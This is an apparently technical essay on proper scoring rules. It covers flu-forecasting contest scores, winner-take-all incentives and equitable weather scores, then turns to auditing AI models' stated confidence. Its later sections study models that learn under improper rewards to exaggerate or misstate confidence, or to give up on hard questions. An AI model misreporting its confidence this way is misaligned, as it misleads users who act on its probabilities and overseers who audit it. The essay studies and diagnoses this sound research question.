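When a forecaster sees outcomes along the way, any measure that reliably tells calibrated records from miscalibrated ones will reward some misreporting on a long enough series. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove this even for independent events in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. For example, suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads on ten coin flips, then the probability of ten events that are certain to happen. About once in a thousand times, all ten flips land tails. An honest forecaster then has ten failures at 0.5 and looks badly calibrated.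 A forecaster who keeps stating 0.5 for the certain events ends with ten successes in twenty forecasts at 0.5 and looks perfectly calibrated.

But the reward can be tiny because such histories are rare. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling error from an existing measure, then add a small multiple of the Brier score. On long series, honest forecasting comes extremely close to the best possible result.

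A calibration measure is harder to make truthful if it must also protect people who act on the forecasts. U-Calibration measures the most that any decision-maker could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that U-Calibration rewards exaggerated uncertainty, and that no complete measure that gives decision-makers this kind of protection can be truthful in every case. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary a little at random, as they might in practice.

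A perfectly truthful measure is available for a language model that answers separate questions without feedback, because this is the simpler setting. That setting does not include a forecasting agent that sees how its earlier questions resolve.

### The FluSight contests

The best-documented case of an improper metric in public use comes from FluSight, the influenza forecasting contests run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, teams submitted probabilities for seven targets. Four were the share of doctors' visits due to flu-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead, divided into bins of 0.1 percentage points. The other three were the week the season would start, the week it would peak and the height of the peak.

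According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, the organizers judged the 2013–14 flu forecasting contest qualitatively, introduced the log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the 2015–16 season. The new version counted probability near the outcome as well as on it. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff et al., 2019) defines that season's score as the logarithm of the total probability in the correct bin and the bins on either side. Later contests allowed five bins on either side for the illness targets and one week on either side for timing. Supporters of this "multibin" score argued that it measured accuracy that matters in practice, and that later corrections to the flu data barely affected it.

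Bracher rewrites the multibin score for a forecast of the peak week as the ordinary log score of a blurred version of that forecast, plus a constant. The blurring replaces each week's probability with the average for that week and its two neighbors. Since the log score is strictly proper, a team does best when its blurred forecast matches its belief. The score therefore favors submitting a forecast sharper than the team's belief, so that the blurring restores the right spread.

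| Belief for weeks 2 to 6 | Best report | Expected score, honest | Expected score, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 25%, 33%, 25%, 8% | Week 3: 25%, week 4: 50%, week 5: 25% | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| 17%, 17%, 33%, 17%, 17% | Week 3: 50%, week 5: 50% | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | Week 3: 91%, week 5: 9% | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the second row, the best-scoring report gives no probability to week 4, which the team considers most likely. In the third row, a team that expects a peak in week 2 scores best by reporting that it is almost certain of week 3.

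To test this in practice, Bracher sharpened the national forecasts that a successful team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17 in this way. The average score improved on all seven targets. The largest gain was for illness one week ahead, where the score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, roughly equivalent to raising the credited probability from 74% to 83%. The sharpened forecasts had spikes separated by gaps and would have been little use to a health department.

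These gains are also evidence that the Los Alamos team had not exploited the score, since fully exploiting it would have left nothing to gain. Another team did most of its internal testing with the proper version. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* that they set the weights of their combined model with the single-bin log score because it rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. One team had the highest overall skill every season from 2014–15 to 2017–18, before and after the formula changed, so its success probably did not depend on the flaw. Bracher considered accidental tuning possible, and this evidence does not rule it out for other teams.

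Bracher published the criticism as a letter in 2019. Reich and colleagues, who had compared the contests' forecasting models over several seasons, had already acknowledged that the score was improper. Their reply, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, discussed which scores are useful in public health. Both sides had a point. Officials do care about near misses, but a metric that is easy to interpret can still be a poor basis for a contest. Bracher suggested ranking teams by a proper score and reporting simpler measures beside it.

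The CDC changed the rule starting with the 2019–20 season, and *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* confirms that the contest then used the single-bin log score. The organizers kept the floor of −10, so the score is still improper, but the remaining distortion is very small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gains by stating a probability of zero only if they believe the event's probability is below about 1 in 8,000.

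### Paying only the winner

A proper score can stop rewarding honest reports when a contest uses it to rank forecasters. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that rain has a 70% chance, and the best Brier score takes the whole prize. If all ten state 0.7, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one states 0.71 while the others state 0.7, that forecaster wins outright whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. The exaggeration worsens that forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

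The others can respond by raising their own reports, until everyone states 1. A forecaster then does best by reporting any lower number, which wins outright if it stays dry. That gives a 30% chance of the prize, compared with 10% for also stating 1.

Adding questions weakens the incentive slowly. Suppose 100 forecasters face 20 independent events, each with a believed probability of 0.7, and 99 of them report honestly. If the last one states 0.8 every time, it wins whenever at least 16 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 24%. Honest reporting would give it a 1% chance. Real rivals disagree with one another, so the numbers would differ, but a forecaster rewarded only for first place does no worse by finishing last than by finishing second. It can therefore gain by seeking a score far from the other forecasters' scores, even if its average score is worse.

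The same thing can happen during training. If only the best-scoring sample in a group earns a reward, and all the samples give the same answer, the sample with the highest stated confidence wins whenever that answer is right. An agent with a belief of 0.7 is then trained towards stating 1, even if the samples are ranked by Brier score. A team that picks the best of twenty checkpoints on a small test also rewards only the top score, and is likely to pick one that scored well by luck.

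Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues addressed the problem in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018) by awarding points through a lottery. For each event, every forecaster gets a proper score between 0 and 1. With n forecasters, the chance of winning that event's single point is

(1 + own score − average of the others' scores)/n.

The forecaster with the most points wins the prize. If two forecasters score 0.91 and 0.75 on an event, the first has a 58% chance of winning that event's point. This chance rises linearly with the forecaster's own score, so the only way to improve the odds is to raise the expected score, and honest reports do that if the events are independent. Awarding points by chance adds luck, so the contest needs many events before the best forecaster is likely to win. If a single winner isn't needed, it is simpler to pay each forecaster in proportion to its own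 proper score.

### Gaming before the outcome and relabelling after it

Weather services have long used scores they call equitable. These scores give every constant forecast the same expected result when outcomes follow their long-run frequencies, so nobody can gain by forecasting "dry" every day in a desert. AUROC likewise gives all constant reports 0.5. Taggart and Loveday object that some constant forecasts are better than others because they are better calibrated.

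They also examine a claim that equitable scores resist hedging, and find that writers have used "hedging" to mean two different things. The first is issuing a forecast that differs from one's belief, before the outcome is known, to get a better score. The second is relabelling forecasts afterwards, when an evaluator takes a finished record of forecasts and outcomes and asks whether changing, say, some of the "light rain" forecasts to "heavy rain" would have improved the average score.

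The Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), a popular score for rain forecasts, is hard to improve by relabelling forecasts. It sorts rain into dry, light and heavy categories, and moving forecasts from one category to a neighboring one improves the score only if forecasts of the original category came true less often than that category occurs in the long run. This is a reasonable check on a finished record, but it doesn't show which forecast the score favors before the outcome is known.

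Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of dry weather, 50% of light rain and 10% of heavy rain. Where 80% of days are dry, the expected SEEPS penalties are 2.25 for forecasting dry weather, 1.00 for light rain and 0.73 for heavy rain. The best forecast is therefore heavy rain, which the forecaster considers least likely. With the same beliefs, the best forecast is light rain where half of days are dry, and dry weather where only 30% are. A weather model tuned to SEEPS could improve its score by predicting too much rain in dry regions and too little in wet ones.

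A forecaster who must name one category cannot report their full belief, so the score determines the rule for choosing that category. A user who doesn't know the rule will misread a forecast of "heavy rain" as meaning that heavy rain is likely.

An equitable score for probabilities can be proper, meaning that misreporting never improves the expected score, and still give an agent no reason to state its exact belief. Jolliffe and Stephenson showed that smooth proper scores can never be equitable, but Taggart and Loveday construct scores with jumps that are both. For a yes-or-no event, their score takes into account only whether the stated probability is above the long-run frequency, along with the outcome. If that frequency is 0.3, an agent with a belief of 0.7 gets the same score for stating 0.31, 0.7 or 0.99.

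When an agent states its confidence, an auditor can run both checks. Relabelling all the answers at 0.7 as 0.9 and rescoring the record shows whether that simple change to the existing reports would raise the score. Only the expected-reward test on f and g shows what an agent would learn to report under the metric.

### What to report

A team should name one proper score in advance and use it to choose between versions. For forecasts of fixed events, this can be the Brier or log score. For a model that picks its own answers, accuracy minus the Brier score also penalizes giving up. The other measures are useful for diagnosis:

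- **Accuracy, by difficulty.** This helps to reveal confidence reward hacking and excessive abstention.
- **ECE, with the number of bins and questions.** The team can simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities to find the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. In the 100-question example this is 0.045, so a measured value of 0.04 is no sign of miscalibration.
- **AUROC or a risk–coverage curve.** Either one exposes a model that states the same confidence for everything, which ECE cannot do.
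- **A table of stated confidence against accuracy.** It shows whether errors come from a few very confident answers or from a general shift, and how many distinct values the model uses.
- **Results on fresh questions for the chosen version.** These remove the luck that helped it win the comparison.

Publishing every report with its outcome lets other people apply a different score later, as Bracher did with the flu forecasts.

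## How to tell a misreport from a wrong belief

A table of stated confidence against accuracy cannot show whether a model is misstating a sound belief or accurately reporting a wrong one. To find out, an auditor can first examine the reward, then compare the model's reports with other measures of what its information supports, and finally retrain it with a different reward.

### Start from the reward

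An auditor first works out the best report under the reward that the training code computes, including any clipping, format penalties and division by the group's standard deviation. The auditor can then look for the pattern that would result.

| Reward | Pattern to look for | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, or a proper score divided by the group's standard deviation | Reports piled up at both ends of the scale | Beliefs that really are close to 0 or 1 |
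| Proper score with too little reward for a right answer | Accuracy lost mainly on hard questions, with confidence near 0 | Poor training on hard questions |
| Hit minus width | Coverage that falls as uncertainty rises | Beliefs that are too narrow on unfamiliar questions |
| Learned judge that favors confidence | High numbers on right and wrong answers alike | A habit the model had before this training |

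Checking the model before training helps rule out what the last column describes. On HotpotQA, for example, Damani and colleagues' base model already had a higher ECE than their RLVR model, so RLVR did not create the overconfidence there.

Stated confidence that is high on every question is weak evidence of a bad reward, because it is so common. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a model that answers questions about images stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 test conditions, including a low-light one where its accuracy was 22%. A linear reward would instead push a model to report the lowest possible confidence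 whenever its belief was below one half.

### Compare the report with other measures

**Agreement across repeated answers.** If a model gives the same answer in nine attempts out of ten, its information probably favors that answer, though a model can also repeat the same mistake every time. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked EF-8B, an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%.

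A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that it writes. Damani and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the tokens of their RLVR model's answers. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. In addition, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to judge the written solutions.

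| Measure of confidence in the RLVR model's answers | HotpotQA: AUROC | ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA, the stated number was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the probe was little better. Answer probability ranked them far better, so the model's output contained information that its stated confidence did not reflect. On the mathematics dataset, the probe did better and answer probability was close to chance. An auditor who used only the probe or only answer probability could easily have missed the information on one of the two datasets.

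Answer probability is also badly inflated in reasoning models. The model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it fills one in, so it assigns those tokens a probability close to 1. The separate classifier avoids this problem, but it shows only that the written solution contains clues, not that the RLVR model had detected them.

**Probes of internal activations.** Sarfati and colleagues got better results from probes on three models that forecast news events:

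| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The lower ECE is weaker evidence of a hidden belief than it looks, because the researchers fitted the probes to answers already marked right or wrong. Rescaling the stated confidence using the same answers would also have lowered its ECE. EF-8B's probe ranks answers no better than the model's stated confidence does, so the probe may contain the same information on a corrected scale.

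GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence because its probe also improved the ranking. The gain in AUROC was still 0.11 after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning already included a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the gain after a similar check was 0.055, which could be due to chance.

The result also depends on which layer the probe reads and when. EF-8B's probes ranked answers best in layers 19 to 24 of 36, while Damani and colleagues used only the final layer, which may partly explain their weak result. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes had lower calibration error when they read activations after the model had worked out its answer rather than before.

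Reading the model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for these measures. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from EF-8B's prompts one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of those cases the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

**Choices between bets.** A model that chooses to answer when a right answer earns one point and an error loses three should believe it has at least a 75% chance of being right. This inference works only if the model responds sensibly to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points and found that neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. Yet when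 the penalty was 10 points or more, only 19% of its choices were the ones its stated confidence called for.

The penalty probably had little effect on the model's choices. If the model had fully accounted for the penalty, those choices would mean that it was more than 90% sure of answers that were mostly wrong. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decision to answer may reflect its real belief better than its stated number does.

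Other models do respond to the stakes, but their choices don't directly reveal their beliefs. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its confidence, measured from calibrated token probabilities, was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. An auditor relying on its choices would have put its confidence at about 46%. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained under the same instruction until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked.

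Stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks ask for it with a single prompt. An auditor should try several wordings before concluding that a gap between two measures reflects the model rather than the prompt.

### Change the reward and nothing else

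The most informative test is to train the same model again with a different reward, keeping the data, prompt and training length fixed. If the model's stated confidence changes but its accuracy does not, the incentive is a more likely cause than a wrong belief.

Tan and colleagues' experiments on BigMath fit this pattern. The strictly proper scheme most lenient towards overconfidence left the model far more overconfident than the k = 1 Brier reward did, but accuracy under the two schemes differed by less than 0.6 points on easy, medium and hard questions. They saw a similar trend in other datasets and models, with one exception that they attribute to badly formatted answers.

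The test shows that the reward caused the difference, but it doesn't show that the lenient scheme favors dishonest reports, because both schemes are strictly proper. The lenient scheme probably just corrected overconfidence too weakly.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a clearer case of a distorted incentive. It made AlphaBet's forecasts worse without significantly changing accuracy. Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into reliability, which measures how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones. Most of the damage was to reliability, as one would expect if the model had exaggerated its forecasts without losing much information.

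It also helps to check how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, measured by AUROC, because exaggeration alone can leave that ranking unchanged. When Damani and colleagues used RLCR instead of RLVR, AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The RLCR model had therefore learned to distinguish good answers from bad ones in its stated confidence, as well as to lower it. RLVR ignores stated confidence, so the RLVR model's reports were not a response to an improper reward.

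| Change after switching to a sound reward | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|
| Reports move, while accuracy, ranking and probe results stay the same | The old reward distorted the reports |
| Reports, ranking and probe results all improve | The model learned to judge its answers better |
| Accuracy rises mainly on hard questions | The old reward favored giving up |
| Reports barely move | The beliefs are wrong, or training was too short or too weak |

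The auditor should repeat each run with several random seeds, since the seed alone can change ECE noticeably, as it did in Turtel and colleagues' experiments.

### What a choice between lotteries can reveal

Economists have a similar problem when people have a stake in what they forecast. For example, a voter may value a prize more if her candidate also wins. Tsakas shows how one extra choice can reveal whether she is exaggerating when she reports a 60% chance of victory.

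The experimenter first asks for the probability, using a proper scoring rule that pays in chances to win a fixed prize. The next step needs an action that would make the event more likely, such as a donation to the candidate's campaign. The voter then chooses between two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin:

| Coin | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Prize and donation | Prize only |
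| Tails | Neither | Donation only |

Suppose the prize is worth 1.5 to her if her candidate wins and 1 otherwise. If she believes the candidate has a 50% chance, her best report is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the donation would raise her belief to 55%. In lottery A the prize comes with the donation, so on heads it is worth 0.55 × 1.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.275 to her. In lottery B it comes without the donation and is worth 1.25. The donation happens half the time in both lotteries, so her wish to help the candidate doesn't affect her choice, and she prefers A because the prize is worth more to her there.

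In general, an agent prefers A exactly when the prize is worth more to it if the event happens, which is also exactly when it overstates the event's probability. An agent that prefers B understates the probability, and an indifferent agent reports honestly. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the donation helps. However, the choice shows only the direction of the misreport, and the difference between the lotteries may be too small for a person to notice. Tsakas proves the result but doesn't test it on people.

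The method does not carry over well to language models. The proof assumes an agent that has a real belief and maximizes expected utility, and Wang and colleagues' results show that models can ignore stakes described in a prompt. A model that learned to exaggerate during training also no longer earns the training reward when an auditor questions it, so its choice of lottery need not reflect the incentive that taught it to exaggerate.

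Even for an ideal agent, the method detects only misreports that have a cause outside the scoring rule, because it assumes the rule is proper. Under a linear score, an agent with no stake in the event would claim certainty when its belief was 0.7 and still be indifferent between the lotteries, so the test would wrongly count the report as honest. The method is useful to economists because they cannot see what a prize is worth to someone in each outcome, whereas a designer who wrote the reward can read those values from the code.

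### Splitting a forecasting error in two

A forecasting agent that searches for its own evidence can also fail by reading too little. Ye and colleagues measure that failure with an information gap, and their reporting gap covers what the agent does with the evidence it has.

Suppose an agent has read some of the news about an election. Given what it has read, the remaining news is equally likely to bring a candidate's chance of winning to 90% or 50%, so the agent's evidence supports 70%, but it reports 80%. Under the Brier loss, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, is the agent's average extra loss compared with an honest forecaster who had read everything. Ye and colleagues prove that the two gaps add up to this average extra loss for any strictly proper score.

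To measure the two parts, they saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after AlphaBet training, then gave each set to four models that could not search. The table shows Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
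| GLM-4.5-Air, after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model forecast better with the articles the agent found after training than with those it found before, by 0.011 to 0.016, so the trained agent's searches were more useful in general. Given the same articles, the trained model beat its earlier version by about 0.06, so roughly four-fifths of the total improvement came from better use of the evidence or better reporting.

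The swaps cannot separate those two. The trained model also did better by about 0.035 with no articles, perhaps because it had better default probabilities or made better use of what it already knew. An auditor could come closer to isolating misreports by training two copies with different rewards and giving both the same saved articles. Neither copy could then gain from better searching, so any difference between them would come from how the rewards had changed their reading or reporting.

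### Does a trained model keep a belief to misreport?

On one view, a model trained with a bad reward keeps a sound belief but states something else. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls this a "readout failure". It cites probes that had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's activations encode calibration and stated confidence in unrelated directions. The image model that always stated about 0.9 also had an internal confidence measure that detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, though each condition had only about 100 examples.

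*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations just after its answer, before it had processed the request for a confidence rating, raised or lowered the rating it later gave. This suggests that the model forms something like a confidence estimate while answering and uses it later.

The opposing view is that training overwrites the belief, so the model has nothing left to misreport. The same parameters produce the belief and the report, and a reward that depends only on the report does nothing to preserve a separate, accurate estimate. The weak HotpotQA probe fits this view, as does a result from Damani and colleagues. After they retrained only the RLVR model's confidence with the Brier score, its confidence ranked answers not much better than chance. However, the same model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, so RLVR had not erased all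 the useful information.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence may measure a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. Models answered questions and rated their confidence, then later decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median AUROC difference was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for ratings in numbers, but only 0.02 for token probabilities.

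The same pattern could arise if a model simply gave its answer whenever a noisy estimate of correctness was high enough. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability. The remainder still predicted the model's decision but was near chance at predicting correctness. If this account is right, a stated 90% may accurately express how ready the model is to stand by its answer, and it would be a mistake to read it as the probability that the answer is correct.

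A model can misreport a sound belief, in the ordinary sense, only if it has an internal estimate that is accurate and guides its behavior. The evidence for these two properties comes mostly from different experiments. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, but that detecting this state did not mean its behavior could be predicted. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found a state that guides behavior. By strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity linked to confidence in Gemma 3 27B, they moved its abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%. But a probe of the model's activations just before it answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probability.

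Sarfati and colleagues found some evidence that a model trained with an improper reward retains information about whether its answers are correct. They trained Qwen3-8B with Ma and colleagues' method, which uses an improper absolute-error reward, and probed it on 580 attempts at competition mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the untrained model. The comparison is imperfect because each model judged its own answers and the probe's training problems overlapped with those used in reinforcement learning.

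A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one with a proper reward and one with an improper reward, and have both judge the same fixed set of answers. Researchers would then fit a new probe to each copy. If the probes did equally well but the reports diverged, the copy trained with the improper reward would have kept the information and learned to misstate it, and retraining its reports might be enough. If its probe got worse along with its reports, returning to an earlier checkpoint would probably work better.
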